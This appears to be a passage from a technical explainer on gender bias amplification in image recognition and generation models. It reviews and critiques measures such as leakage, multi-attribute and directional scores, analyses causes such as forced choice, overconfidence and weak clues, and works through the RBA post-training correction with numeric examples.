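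The averages also hide large differences between objects. When the people were fully masked, task-to-gender amplification rose from 1.6 to 31.2 percentage points for keyboards but fell from −2.9 to −15.3 for spoons. Anyone using the directional measure should look at the results for each object as well as the mean.

### Variation between training runs

Training a neural network involves chance, for example in the order of the photographs. Two runs of the same program can produce models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Training optimizes accuracy without regard to whether the errors fall evenly on men and women, so a fairness score can vary a good deal between runs even when accuracy barely changes.

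Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to predict whether a face was young or had a big nose. Accuracy ranked the networks consistently, but the confidence intervals for gender-to-task amplification overlapped too much to tell which network was fairest. When they changed how strongly gender was correlated with the label in the training data, the differences in amplification were large enough to support a conclusion. They also surveyed 48 fairness papers from leading conferences and found that 25 reported a fairness result without error bars.

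A basic confidence interval is easy to calculate. Suppose five runs give scores of 0.010, 0.014, 0.008, 0.017 and 0.011. The mean is 0.012 and the standard deviation is about 0.0035. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of five and multiplying by 2.78, the usual factor for a 95% interval with five values, gives a margin of 0.0044, so the interval is 0.012 ± 0.0044. A second model that scored 0.015 in a single run could easily be no worse than this one.

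Repeated training runs do not show how much the score depends on which photographs were held out, since every run uses the same ones. To measure this, Wang and Russakovsky suggest bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the held-out set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score on each. Bootstrapping also works for a model that is too expensive to train five times.

### Leakage

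All of these measures treat each activity or object separately, but a model could also reveal gender through the combination of its outputs. A handbag, a wine glass and a cake may together suggest a woman more strongly than any one of them alone. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang et al., 2019) measures this with a second classifier, called an attacker. The attacker gets only a list of objects or an activity, not the photograph, and has to guess the person's gender. The test uses equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

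Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from the true labels, and model leakage is its accuracy from the model's output. The model's mistakes obscure what the labels reveal about gender, so the two can't be compared fairly without an adjustment. Tianlu Wang and colleagues flip true labels at random until they are only as accurate as the model, then measure dataset leakage again. Amplification is model leakage minus this adjusted dataset leakage. The table gives the results in percent for models that don't predict gender.

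| Dataset | Dataset leakage | Adjusted for accuracy | Model leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| imSitu | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |

Without the adjustment, amplification on COCO would be under 3 points instead of 9.9. The adjustment assumes that a model's mistakes are random, but real mistakes have patterns that need not involve gender. For example, models miss small objects more often than large ones. Such mistakes might weaken the link between objects and gender less than random ones do, in which case some of the 9.9 points would have nothing to do with gender bias.

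A more serious weakness is that the attacker is given yes-or-no labels for the dataset, but for the model it is given the continuous scores that the model computes before turning them into yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model gives "cooking" a score of 0.9 whenever a woman is cooking and 0.8 whenever a man is. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels all these photographs correctly, so its yes-or-no answers reveal no more about gender than the true labels do. But an attacker that is given the scores can tell the men from the women every time.

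The published differences therefore combine bias in the model's answers with the extra detail in its scores, and the paper doesn't separate the two. The result is stable across attackers, with model leakage on COCO between 68.5% and 71.0% for attackers with one to four layers, trained on anything from a quarter to all of the data. But every attacker was given scores, so these tests don't separate the two either. The same problem affects the paper's best-known finding, that balancing the data hardly reduces amplification.

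The remedy is to turn the model's scores into yes-or-no predictions before giving them to the attacker. The original version, which uses the scores themselves, is still useful for a product that exposes them, such as an image search that ranks its results by score. In that case it describes only the model and doesn't give a fair comparison with the data.

Leakage also doesn't show the direction of bias. A newly trained attacker could predict gender as easily from the output of a model that reversed every stereotype in the data as from one that reproduced them. And because leakage is a single percentage, it doesn't identify which objects are responsible.

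### Combinations of labels

In imSitu, unloading is an activity that leans male, and indoor scenes lean male too. But photographs of someone unloading indoors lean female. Men tend to unload packages outdoors, while women unload laundry or dishes indoors. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, use this example to argue that a measure should cover combinations of labels as well as single ones. (This is Dora Zhao again.)

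Their multi-attribute measure computes the usual bias score for every combination $m$ that appears in both the training and test data. With two genders, the undirected version is

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m}\left|\tilde b(m,g_m)-b^*(m,g_m)\right|$$

where $|M|$ is the number of combinations, $g_m$ is the majority gender for $m$ in training, and $b^*$ and $\tilde b$ are the bias scores in the training labels and the predictions, as before. They report the variance of the changes alongside the mean, to show whether a few combinations account for most of it. There is also a version for each direction.

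They tested the idea on handwritten digits, where they could control the data. They divided the digits into two arbitrary groups and turned some corner pixels white, so that no single corner was associated with either group but certain pairs were. One pair appeared with the first group 80% of the time in training and 92% in the predictions. Another pair went from 80% to 99%. The single-label measures gave 0.0, while the multi-attribute measure gave 9.2 on a scale where 100 stands for a change of 1. This is convincing evidence that amplification can occur in combinations of labels even when single-label measures show none.

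The absolute value bars are harder to defend. Dora Zhao and colleagues added them because an increase for one label can cancel a decrease for another. In one of their digit models, changes of 0.61 and −0.60 averaged to almost zero. But with absolute values, a model that shrinks a skew gets the same score as one that enlarges it by the same amount. The directional version has the same problem because the bars remove its sign. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* also makes this criticism.

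The paper's own results show how much absolute values can hide. On a version of COCO balanced for single objects, the undirected score was 21.9 with absolute values and −16.3 without them. The first score is growth in bias plus shrinkage, and the second is growth minus shrinkage, so growth was 2.8 and shrinkage was 19.1. This means that 19.1 of the 21.9 the paper reports as amplification on COCO is movement toward a more even split. On imSitu the scores were 9.4 and −2.4, so shrinkage (5.9) was larger than growth (3.5) there as well.

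Dora Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting both versions. They also point out that shrinkage can do harm. For example, women make up 52% of the people typing in imSitu, and a model that under-predicts women typing could reinforce a stereotype. That is a fair point about typing, but it doesn't justify calling all shrinkage amplification.

Chance may explain some of these numbers too. Many combinations are rare, and one that appears three times in training, always with a man, can only become less skewed. Taking absolute values also keeps chance errors from cancelling out. If a combination appears in four held-out photographs and men and women are equally likely, the share of men will differ from 0.5 by 0.19 on average even when the model makes no mistakes, which is 19 on the paper's scale and not far from the score for COCO. The undirected score rises as combinations get larger. Dora Zhao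 and colleagues interpret this as more bias, but noise would also produce it, because larger combinations are rarer.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, argue that the measure is unstable for rare combinations. They also argue that it confuses differences between the training and test sets with bias in the model, because it compares predictions on test images with labels on training images. They demonstrated this second problem with coloured digits. In training, the colours went with particular digits 99% of the time, but the test digits followed different proportions. A model they had trained to ignore colour was far more accurate than an ordinary one (74.6% against 25.5%), yet it got a worse multi-attribute score (26.7 against 14.5) because it did not carry the training proportions over to the test set.

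Their replacement, Scaled Bias Amplification, compares the predictions with the true labels of the same test images. This ranks both digit models correctly, with scores of 0.32 and 1.07. The measure then divides each combination's difference by the square root of the number of test images that show it. This increases the noise from rare combinations, although Dwivedi and colleagues present it as protection against that noise. A combination with four images gets ten times the weight of one with 400, even though its share is far less certain. The measure also keeps the absolute values.

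A simpler method from the same paper works better. It leaves out combinations that appear too few times in the training data. On COCO, the original multi-attribute measure barely distinguished the ordinary model, which scored 8.5, from the one trained to reduce bias, which scored 7.9. With the rare combinations left out, the scores were 8.5 and 0.7.

### Balanced data

Measures that count single labels can miss bias amplification when the training data are balanced. *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable* (2024) gives the example of a dataset in which half the photographs of cooking show women. Most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't, but nobody has labelled the hairnets. A model may learn to connect hairnets and cooking with women, and then predict women too often in cooking scenes that contain a hairnet.

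Suppose half of the men and half of the women in the held-out photographs are cooking, and a model predicts cooking for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The 2017 measure gives zero because neither gender had a majority in training. The directional measure also gives zero, because gender and cooking were unrelated in training. The sign is therefore $-1$ for both genders, and the changes of $+0.10$ and $-0.10$ cancel. If the model instead predicted cooking for 70% of the women and 50% of the men, the directional measure would give $-0.10$, which counts as a reduction in bias.

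The paper's solution is Directional Predictability Amplification (DPA). Like leakage, DPA measures how well one thing predicts another, but it measures each direction separately, so it can identify the direction of amplification. For gender-to-task amplification, it compares how well gender predicts the activity in the labels and in the model's output. In the first example, knowing someone's gender doesn't help you guess the true label, so the guesses are right 50% of the time. But if you guess that the model predicted "cooking" for every woman and "not cooking" for every man, you are right 60% of the time. DPA therefore detects amplification where the counts gave zero.

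DPA repairs a real fault, but that fault is in the sign, not the counts. Subtracting the men's rate from the women's gives a gap of zero in the labels and 20 percentage points in the predictions. For a single activity, this subtraction is easier to explain than DPA and requires no second classifier. Predictability is more useful when there are many labels and no single gap sums up the result. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* has since extended the predictability approach to captions, while *BRIDGE the Gap* still builds on the older directional measure.

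### Which measure to use

The choice of measure depends mainly on whether the model predicts gender. If it doesn't, task-to-gender amplification can't occur, and the 2017 measure can't be used because it counts gender predictions. Wang and Russakovsky therefore suggest first asking whether a system needs to predict gender at all. Even without gender predictions, measuring gender-to-task amplification requires gender labels for the held-out photographs.

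| Does the model predict gender? | Training data | Labels examined | Suitable measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Skewed | One at a time | Gender-to-task amplification | Expect tiny values for rare objects |
| Yes | Skewed | One at a time | Both directional measures, reported separately | Use the 2017 measure only for comparison with older results |
| No | Balanced | One at a time | Gap between men's and women's rates in labels and predictions, or gender-to-task DPA | Ignore a zero from the 2017 or directional measure |
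| Yes | Balanced | One at a time | The same gap, plus the change in predicted gender for each activity or object, or DPA in both directions | Check whether the model over-predicts one gender everywhere |
| Yes or no | Skewed or balanced | Many, for one overall figure | Leakage | Give the second classifier yes-or-no predictions as well as yes-or-no labels |
| Yes | Skewed or balanced | Many, to find the combinations responsible | Multi-attribute measure, with and without absolute values | Leave out rare combinations and compare with held-out labels |
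| No | Skewed or balanced | Many, to find the combinations responsible | Gender-to-task version of the multi-attribute measure | Take the same precautions, and expect small values |

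## Finding out why a model amplifies

Amplification can come from a model's scores or from the way the model turns them into an answer. The scores may amplify bias because the model had too little data, trained too much, or learned a misleading clue that was easier to learn than the right one. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to identify the cause before changing anything.

### Having to choose one gender

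The simplest cause is that the model is forced to choose one gender. When a photograph doesn't make the person's gender clear, as with the cook seen from behind, the model chooses the more likely one.

This could account for the whole cooking result. Suppose gender is obvious in half of the photographs and impossible to see in the other half, and 67% of the cooks in each half are women. A model that labels the obvious half correctly and labels all the other cooks "woman" will describe 83.5% of the cooks as women, close to the 84% that Zhao and colleagues measured.

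In real photographs, the evidence is usually somewhere between obvious and absent. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived what the best possible classifier does in that case. In their setting, everything it can see about a person comes down to one number, which tends to be higher for women. The men's numbers follow a bell curve centred on $-D/2$ and the women's numbers follow one centred on $+D/2$, both with a standard deviation of 1. A larger $D$ means that the photographs separate the genders better. If a share $p$ of the cooks are women, the classifier makes the fewest mistakes by answering "woman" whenever the number is above

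$$\beta = -\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With equal numbers of men and women, this cut-off is zero, halfway between the two centres. When women are the majority, it moves toward the men's side, and it moves further if $D$ is small. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The classifier then labels a share $\Phi(\beta + D/2)$ of the men correctly and mistakes a share $\Phi(\beta - D/2)$ of the women for men. Everyone else gets the label "woman", so the predicted share of women is

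$$1-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right)$$

The table gives the results for 67% women. The last column is the accuracy after moving the cut-off so that exactly 67% of the predicted labels are "woman".

| Distance D | Predicted share of women | Men labelled correctly | Best accuracy | Accuracy without amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7% | 74% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
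| 1 | 78.6% | 42% | 73.2% | 72.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.8% | 12% | 67.8% | 64.0% |

These figures are only illustrative, because real photographs don't follow bell curves exactly. But the formula works fairly well on real data that roughly fit its assumptions. It predicts that the majority label will gain about 9 percentage points on a diabetes dataset and about 16 on a survey of drug use. Leino and colleagues measured gains of 8 and 12 with a simple classifier built on the same assumptions.

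Removing all the amplification from definite labels therefore means losing some accuracy. The loss is tiny when the photographs separate the genders well and almost four points when they barely do. Leino and colleagues call this part of the amplification unavoidable, which is true for a fixed set of clues. But sharper photographs or a better network would increase $D$, which raises accuracy and lowers amplification. A system that can answer "unclear" also avoids the problem.

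### Amplification in the probabilities

If the forced choice were the only cause, amplification would disappear when we add up the model's probabilities instead of counting its labels. A model that gives each of 100 cooks of unclear gender a 67% probability of being a woman labels all 100 as women, but its probabilities add up to 67 women.

Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) tried this with a CRF on imSitu in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*. They used the 2017 measure, except that each possible description of a photograph contributed its probability to the count. If a photograph had a probability of 0.5 for "woman cooking" and 0.3 for "man cooking", they added both numbers to the totals for cooking.

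Jia and colleagues measured a mean amplification of 0.032 in the model's probabilities and 0.097 in its top predictions, so about a third of the amplification was present before its top predictions were selected. The men's share moved by more than 0.05 for 109 activities in the probabilities and for 173 in the top predictions. When Jia and colleagues adjusted the probabilities to remove the amplification in them, the amplification in the top predictions also fell by about a third, to 0.067. Zhao and colleagues had found only 0.050 in top predictions on the same dataset, so the fraction already present in the probabilities may well differ between models too.

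Training rewards a CRF for matching the proportions in its data, so it is surprising that its probabilities amplify at all. Jia and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. As their model began to overfit, meaning that it fitted its training photographs more closely without improving on new ones, its probabilities moved toward 0 and 1. If a model gives "woman" a probability of 95% for a cook seen from behind, when 67% would be right, the probability already includes most of the amplification that the forced choice would produce. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately and left the cause as an open question.

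Image generators provide separate evidence that a model can amplify bias without a forced choice. A generator draws its images at random, so it could produce men and women in the training proportions. But in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, generators trained on faces that were 58% female produced 59.7% women with two encoding blocks (groups of layers that condense the image) and 71.2% with six. A two-block generator with about as many parameters as the six-block one produced 59.2%, so the increase came from depth, not the number of parameters. The paper's explanation is that deeper networks represent images more abstractly, which makes rare kinds of image merge with common ones.

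The settings people choose after training also affect how much a model amplifies bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained generators fixed and changed only how they produced images. One setting, guidance, pushes an image toward what the model associates with the prompt and away from what it would generate without one. Images had less bias than the training data when guidance was low and more when it was high. Roos and colleagues think this happens because strong guidance favours the most typical image for a prompt, which is similar to the forced choice. The number of steps in which the generator refines an image also had an effect, and changing it moved the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7% for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer".

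*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) examines why image generators exaggerate male majorities more often than female ones. In Stable Diffusion 3, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share in 75.0% of tests on mostly male occupations and 70.8% of tests on mostly female ones. Without a prompt, the model tends to draw women. Guidance moves images away from those unprompted ones, and so toward men. The four-point gap is weak evidence with only 100 tests, but the asymmetry shrank when the researchers reduced the model's lean toward women.

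### Too much weight on weak clues

Leino and colleagues also found a kind of amplification that doesn't improve accuracy. It happens when a model has many weak clues that mostly favour the same label. In a kitchen, these might be a patterned oven glove, a row of spice jars and a certain style of tile, each slightly more common in photographs of women. Each clue should get little weight. If training gives each one slightly too much, the errors add up and the model labels too many men as women.

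They demonstrated this with artificial data in which two classes were equally common, so that the forced choice could not favour either. Each class had one strong clue, but all the weak clues pointed to the same class. They trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights slightly after each small batch of examples. With 1,000 weak clues, the classifier predicted the class they pointed to about 74% of the time, although only 50% of the examples belonged to it.

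The weights on the weak clues were too large. As the number of training examples grew, the weights shrank toward the right size, and the excess predictions decreased with them. When logistic regression was trained on the same data with a different algorithm, L-BFGS, the effect was smaller and appeared in fewer cases.

The same thing seems to happen in image recognition. Leino and colleagues trained a network to predict whether annotators had called a celebrity's face attractive. The annotators had called 50.4% of the faces attractive, but the network applied the label to about 58%. Discarding the network's weak clues cut the excess from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2 without reducing accuracy, which rose slightly from 79.6% to 79.9%.

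Leino and colleagues measure how much a model over-predicts one label across the whole dataset. An example from gender recognition is the COCO model that answered "man" too often everywhere. Their measure is less informative about a model that gets the overall gender ratio right but exaggerates the ratio for cooking.

### When gender is easier to see than the activity

It is hard to change one property of real photographs without changing others, so for *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Melissa Hall and colleagues built datasets in which they could set the bias themselves. They took three collections of small images of clothes, animals and everyday objects, and randomly divided the kinds of object into a "positive" and a "negative" class. The model had to predict an image's class instead of recognising an activity. They inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative,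 to create two groups in place of men and women. A network could tell whether an image was inverted with 100% accuracy on the clothes and 96% on CIFAR-100, the most varied collection.

The researchers set the strength of the bias with a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 0.5. They inverted positive images at a rate of $0.5-\epsilon$ and negative ones at a rate of $0.5+\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so a model could classify 80% of the images correctly from inversion alone. They measured the equivalent of gender-to-task amplification and repeated most experiments with 20 random divisions of the classes.

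There was no amplification at $\epsilon = 0$, where the data had no bias. Amplification generally grew with the bias in the data until that bias came close to its maximum, $\epsilon = 0.5$. At the maximum, amplification is impossible, and on CIFAR-100 the bias even shrank slightly, probably because the model sometimes failed to detect that an image was inverted.

Very small and very large models amplified more than those in between, whether size meant the number of layers or their width. Amplification was also higher at very low and very high weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's internal numbers small and so limits what it can learn. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model must rely on the easiest clue, while a large one can learn both clues and uses the group to become more certain. The weight decay that gave the least amplification ($5.2 \times 10^{-4}$) was higher than the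 one that gave the best accuracy ($1.9 \times 10^{-4}$), so tuning for accuracy alone would not have found it.

Training set size had the opposite pattern, with amplification highest for medium-sized sets. Amplification was lower with more data, and also with very little. Hall and colleagues think that models trained on so few images memorise accidental details and do not learn the bias.

Their results only partly support the idea that overconfidence causes amplification. Among larger models, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among smaller ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

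Amplification also changed a great deal during training. It was strongest early on, fell as accuracy improved, and crept up again near the end. At that early stage, the model was accurate on images that fitted the bias and very inaccurate on the others, which suggests that it was classifying images mostly by whether they were inverted.

Two further experiments tested that explanation. In one, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to say whether an image was inverted while the object determined its group. The task was now easier than recognising the group, and the model reduced the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. In the other, they made each image by blending two pictures, one showing the class and one showing the group:

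$$I = \eta\, I_{\text{group}} + (1-\eta)\, I_{\text{class}}$$

Raising $\eta$ makes the group easier to see and the class harder to see. When $\eta$ was low, the model reduced the bias. Once $\eta$ passed 0.5 and the group picture became the more visible one, amplification rose steadily and became positive. Hall and colleagues conclude that models amplify bias mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class.

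This is convincing for their task, partly because $\eta$ changes the visibility but not the bias in the labels. It is also consistent with Wang and Russakovsky's COCO experiment, where hiding the people increased task-to-gender amplification.

The forced choice may also explain much of this result, because Hall and colleagues counted definite answers. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, 80% of inverted images are negative. For a model that always detects the inversion but has weaker evidence about the class, Leino and colleagues' formula with $p = 0.8$ gives 84% negative answers for inverted images at $D = 2$ and 94% at $D = 1$. The harder the class is to see, the more often the model answers with the group's usual class. The forced choice doesn't explain the results for larger models, though. Their accuracy kept rising with depth and width, which should have lowered amplification, but beyond a certain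 size amplification rose.

The finding is awkward to apply to real photographs because measuring how easily a model can recognise gender usually means training a gender classifier, which the developers may have good reasons not to do. The study also covers only small images, two classes and two groups.

### The order in which a model learns

Newer theoretical work supports the idea that models learn easy and common patterns first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified network learns a misleading clue faster than the right one if the misleading clue is common and stronger. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the right answer depends on a combination of two inputs, neither of which is useful alone. An easy misleading clue eventually suppresses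 this combination. The proof that this always happens covers the case where the correlation is as strong as possible. For cooking, that would mean a dataset with no male cooks, so the proof doesn't settle what happens at 67%.

A model can also neglect a pattern because it is rare. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's training error into a part from the majority group and a part from the minority group. It proves that if the minority's part is small enough, every solution for the full data is within a distance of $4\tau/\delta$ of one that ignores the minority, where $\tau$ limits how strongly the minority can pull on the model and $\delta$ measures how firmly the majority holds it in place.

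Training tends to move the model toward the majority's solution first, and the remaining pull toward the right one is weak. In one experiment with a minority of 3%, the two solutions differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the model's parameters, but moving from the first to the second took 469 more passes through the data.

Bachoc and colleagues also measured how much longer a model takes to reach 90% accuracy on the minority than 90% accuracy overall. On American census data, where women with high incomes made up 3% of the training set, it took 416% longer. On the image collection CIFAR-10, with one of the ten classes cut to 50 images, the extra time ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest. A developer who stops training when overall accuracy looks good can therefore end up with a model that has barely learned the minority.

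They recommend larger networks and longer training. But most of these accuracies were measured on the training examples, so a model can improve them by memorising those examples. The accuracies also measure mistakes on a minority instead of a gender ratio. Jia and colleagues and Hall and colleagues both found signs that too much training causes its own problems. It is safer to save the model at several points during training and measure amplification at each.

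### Accuracy gaps in balanced data

A model can treat two groups differently even when the groups are the same size and have no association with the labels. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) trained a separate model on each group, then one model on both, and compared the accuracy gap between the groups in each case. If the gap is larger in the combined model, that model has favoured the group that is easier to learn.

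For a common network, ResNet-18, the accuracy gap was 1.19 times as large in the combined model, averaged over many artificial tasks. For LeNet, a small older network, it was only 0.84 times as large, but LeNet was inaccurate on everything. Making ResNet-18 wider brought its ratio close to 1, and the ratio peaked early in training. In another test, where ResNet-18 estimated people's ages from their faces, with equal numbers and the same spread of ages in each racial group, the combined model increased the gap between Black people and almost every other group.

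Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived formulas for when this happens. They define amplification as

$$\frac{|R_2(f)-R_1(f)|}{|R_2(f_2)-R_1(f_1)|}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the errors on the two groups in new data, $f$ is the combined model, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the models for each group alone. A value above 1 means that the combined model widens the gap. This is a different quantity from the growth of a gender ratio, so the theory cannot directly explain why 33% male cooks became 16%.

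The derivation needs strong assumptions. Each group's features must follow a bell curve in many dimensions, and the correct output must be a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The model must be a simple network that multiplies its inputs by random numbers and learns only the weights that come after. The numbers of examples, features and parameters must all be very large and stay in fixed proportions to each other. Subramonian and colleagues can then calculate the expected error on each group without training a model.

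The formulas predict amplification even when the groups are the same size, which agrees with Bell and Sagun. They also predict especially strong amplification when a model has more parameters than examples and about as many features as examples. With very strong regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) or very short training, the ratio stays near 1. As training continues, it rises in models with more parameters than examples and falls in models with fewer.

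When Subramonian and colleagues trained such models on artificial data that met the assumptions, the results closely followed the formulas, although some measurements varied a lot between runs. They also tested one prediction on an ordinary image network. They coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. The theory predicts that a combined model will narrow the gap here, because it can apply what it learns from the cleaner red labels to the green digits, and the network did narrow the gap.

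This test supports the theory in a case where bias shrinks, so it is weaker support for the theory's predictions about when bias grows. The theory also predicts that in models with more parameters than examples, amplification rises with training time and then levels off, but Bell and Sagun saw it peak early and then fall in real networks. The theory is a good reason to check both model size and training time, but developers can't use it to choose the settings.

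### Matching checks to causes

Checks that use an existing model take the least work, so they should come first. Adding up the model's probabilities takes a few lines of code, as does comparing its confidence with its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Good calibration doesn't rule out amplification, because having to choose a single answer amplifies bias even when the probabilities are right. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, which can be well calibrated and still show gender bias. Calibration should therefore be checked separately for men and women.

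The checks that require retraining need several runs for each setting. More than one cause can apply to the same model.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the probabilities instead of counting answers | Amplification disappears | The forced choice |
| Add up the probabilities instead of counting answers | Amplification shrinks but remains | The forced choice, plus a problem in the scores |
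| Compare confidence with accuracy on held-out photographs | The model is too confident, and more so later in training | Overfitting |
| Compare the overall share of "man" in the predictions and the labels | The model over-predicts one gender everywhere | A badly placed decision threshold, or too much weight on weak clues |
| Measure amplification at several points during training | It is high early on and still falling at the end | Training stopped while the model relied on easy or common patterns |
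| Compare how accurately a model recognises gender and the activity | Gender is much easier | Gender serves as a shortcut to the activity |
| Compare how accurately a model recognises gender and the activity | The activity is much easier | The activity serves as a shortcut to gender |
| Train with more data, or without the weakest clues | Amplification falls and accuracy holds or improves | Too much weight on weak clues |
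| Try smaller and larger models and different weight decay | Amplification changes while the data stay the same | A model too limited to learn the harder clue, or large enough to exploit both |
| Balance the labels and train again | Amplification remains | Clues to gender that nobody labelled |
| Train separate models for men and women | The accuracy gap is smaller than in the combined model | The combined model favours the group it finds easier |
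| For an image generator, change the guidance and the number of steps | The gender ratio moves without retraining | The sampling settings |

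## Correcting the predictions after training

The least disruptive way to reduce bias amplification is to adjust the trained model's predictions without changing the model. RBA, the method in the 2017 paper, raises or lowers the scores for "man" and "woman" separately for each activity until the predicted gender ratios come close to those in the training data. Later researchers applied the same idea to probabilities, and two of them found that a single threshold change removed more of the measured amplification on COCO than RBA had.

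### How RBA works

For each activity, let $M$ be the number of photographs that the model labels as a man doing it, and $W$ the number it labels as a woman doing it. RBA tries to satisfy the constraint

$$b^*-\gamma \;\le\; \frac{M}{M+W} \;\le\; b^*+\gamma$$

where $b^*$ is the men's share in the training labels and $\gamma$ is a margin chosen by the user. Zhao and colleagues used a margin of 0.05. Men make up 0.33 of the cooks in training, so their share of the predicted cooks has to lie between 0.28 and 0.38. For COCO, objects take the place of activities.

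This constraint applies to a ratio across many photographs, so it can't be checked on one photograph alone. Whether to change a cook's predicted gender from woman to man depends on how many cooks in the other photographs the model labeled as men. Zhao and colleagues therefore corrected the predictions for the whole development or test set at once. They used the ratios from the training labels, not the true labels of the held-out photographs.

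Many sets of labels would satisfy the constraints, and RBA looks for the one with the highest total score from the CRF. This favours changing the labels that the model was least sure about. Finding the exact answer for thousands of photographs together is very hard, so Zhao and colleagues used an approximate method called Lagrangian relaxation, which turns each constraint into a penalty:

$$L=\sum_i f(y^i,i)-\sum_j \lambda_j v_j$$

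Here $f(y^i,i)$ is the logarithm of the CRF's score for description $y^i$ of image $i$. The violation $v_j$ is the amount by which the labels break constraint $j$, and the multiplier $\lambda_j$ sets the size of the penalty. Each activity has two constraints, one against too few men and one against too many:

$$v_{\text{few}}=(b^*-\gamma)(M+W)-M \qquad v_{\text{many}}=M-(b^*+\gamma)(M+W)$$

Both violations are sums over photographs, so the penalty splits into a separate amount for each one. As long as the multipliers stay fixed, the model can again label every photograph on its own, using its ordinary procedure with slightly different scores. The method then works in a loop:

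1. Set every multiplier to zero and label all the photographs.
2. Count the men and women for each activity and calculate the violations.
3. Add $\eta v_j$ to each multiplier, where $\eta$ is the step size, and reset any negative multiplier to zero.
4. Label all the photographs again with the new penalties and go back to step 2.

The loop stops when the labels satisfy every constraint or after a maximum number of rounds. Zhao and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 and at most 100 rounds.

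### One update for cooking

Suppose the model labels 100 photographs as a man or a woman cooking, and 16 of them show men. The lower limit is 0.28, so the violation is

$$0.28 \times 84 - 0.72 \times 16 = 12$$

The model should label 28 of the 100 cooks as men but labels only 16, a shortfall of 12. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises from 0 to 1.2.

In the next round, the score of every "man cooking" description rises by $0.72 \times 1.2 = 0.864$ and the score of every "woman cooking" description falls by $0.28 \times 1.2 = 0.336$, a relative shift of 1.2 in favour of "man". Because the scores are logarithms, the odds of "man" against "woman" increase by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. Before the update, the model chose "man" if it gave that description more than 50% of the probability shared between the two, but now it needs only about 23%.

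RBA therefore acts much like a separate gender threshold for each activity. The main difference is that it can also change the activity. The score for "man cooking" rises by 0.864 relative to descriptions of other activities too, so a photograph that the model had labelled "man baking" by a small margin may become "man cooking". Similarly, a photograph narrowly labelled "woman cooking" may become "woman baking". Both changes raise the men's share of cooks without changing anyone's gender label. In COCO, each photograph has one gender label but may contain several objects, and RBA sums the adjustments for all of them.

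### What RBA achieved in 2017

Zhao and colleagues report the results below. An activity or object counts as a violation if men's share in the predictions differs from their share in the training data by more than 0.05. The accuracy column gives the usual score for each task. For imSitu, this is how often the model gets both the activity and the noun in a role right. For COCO, it is mean average precision, which measures how reliably the model finds each kind of object.

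| Photographs | Violations | Mean amplification | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, development | 154 → 107 | 0.050 → 0.024 | 24.07 → 23.97 |
| imSitu, test | 149 → 102 | 0.042 → 0.025 | 24.14 → 24.01 |
| COCO, development | 40 → 24 | 0.032 → 0.022 | 45.27 → 45.19 |
| COCO, test | 38 → 16 | 0.040 → 0.021 | 45.40 → 45.38 |

On the test sets, RBA removed 40.5% of the amplification on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO. Accuracy fell only a tiny amount, but neither accuracy score measures gender predictions well. The COCO score covers only objects. In imSitu, gender is one role among several, so a wrong gender label lowers the score only slightly if the other roles, such as tool and place, are right. It would have been useful to know how many people's gender labels RBA corrected and how many it made wrong.

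Some amplification would remain even if RBA worked perfectly, because the penalty disappears once a ratio is inside the margin. The constraint also applies in both directions. If the model has made an activity's gender ratio more even by more than 0.05, RBA pushes it back toward the skew in the training data. This is a drawback for someone who wants less skewed predictions rather than predictions that match the data.

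After RBA, 102 of the 212 activities in the imSitu test set still violated their constraints. In the development set, for example, the men's share for cooking rose from 16% to 20%, short of the 28% that the constraint required.

Zhao and colleagues found that RBA worked least well on activities that were only slightly skewed in training. They suggest that the bias in these activities is in the images themselves, so an adjustment that ignores the image can't easily remove it. This is unlikely to be the main reason, given how the multipliers grow. If an activity stayed one man short for 100 rounds, its multiplier would reach 10 and the odds of "man" would be about 22,000 times higher, enough to change almost any prediction.

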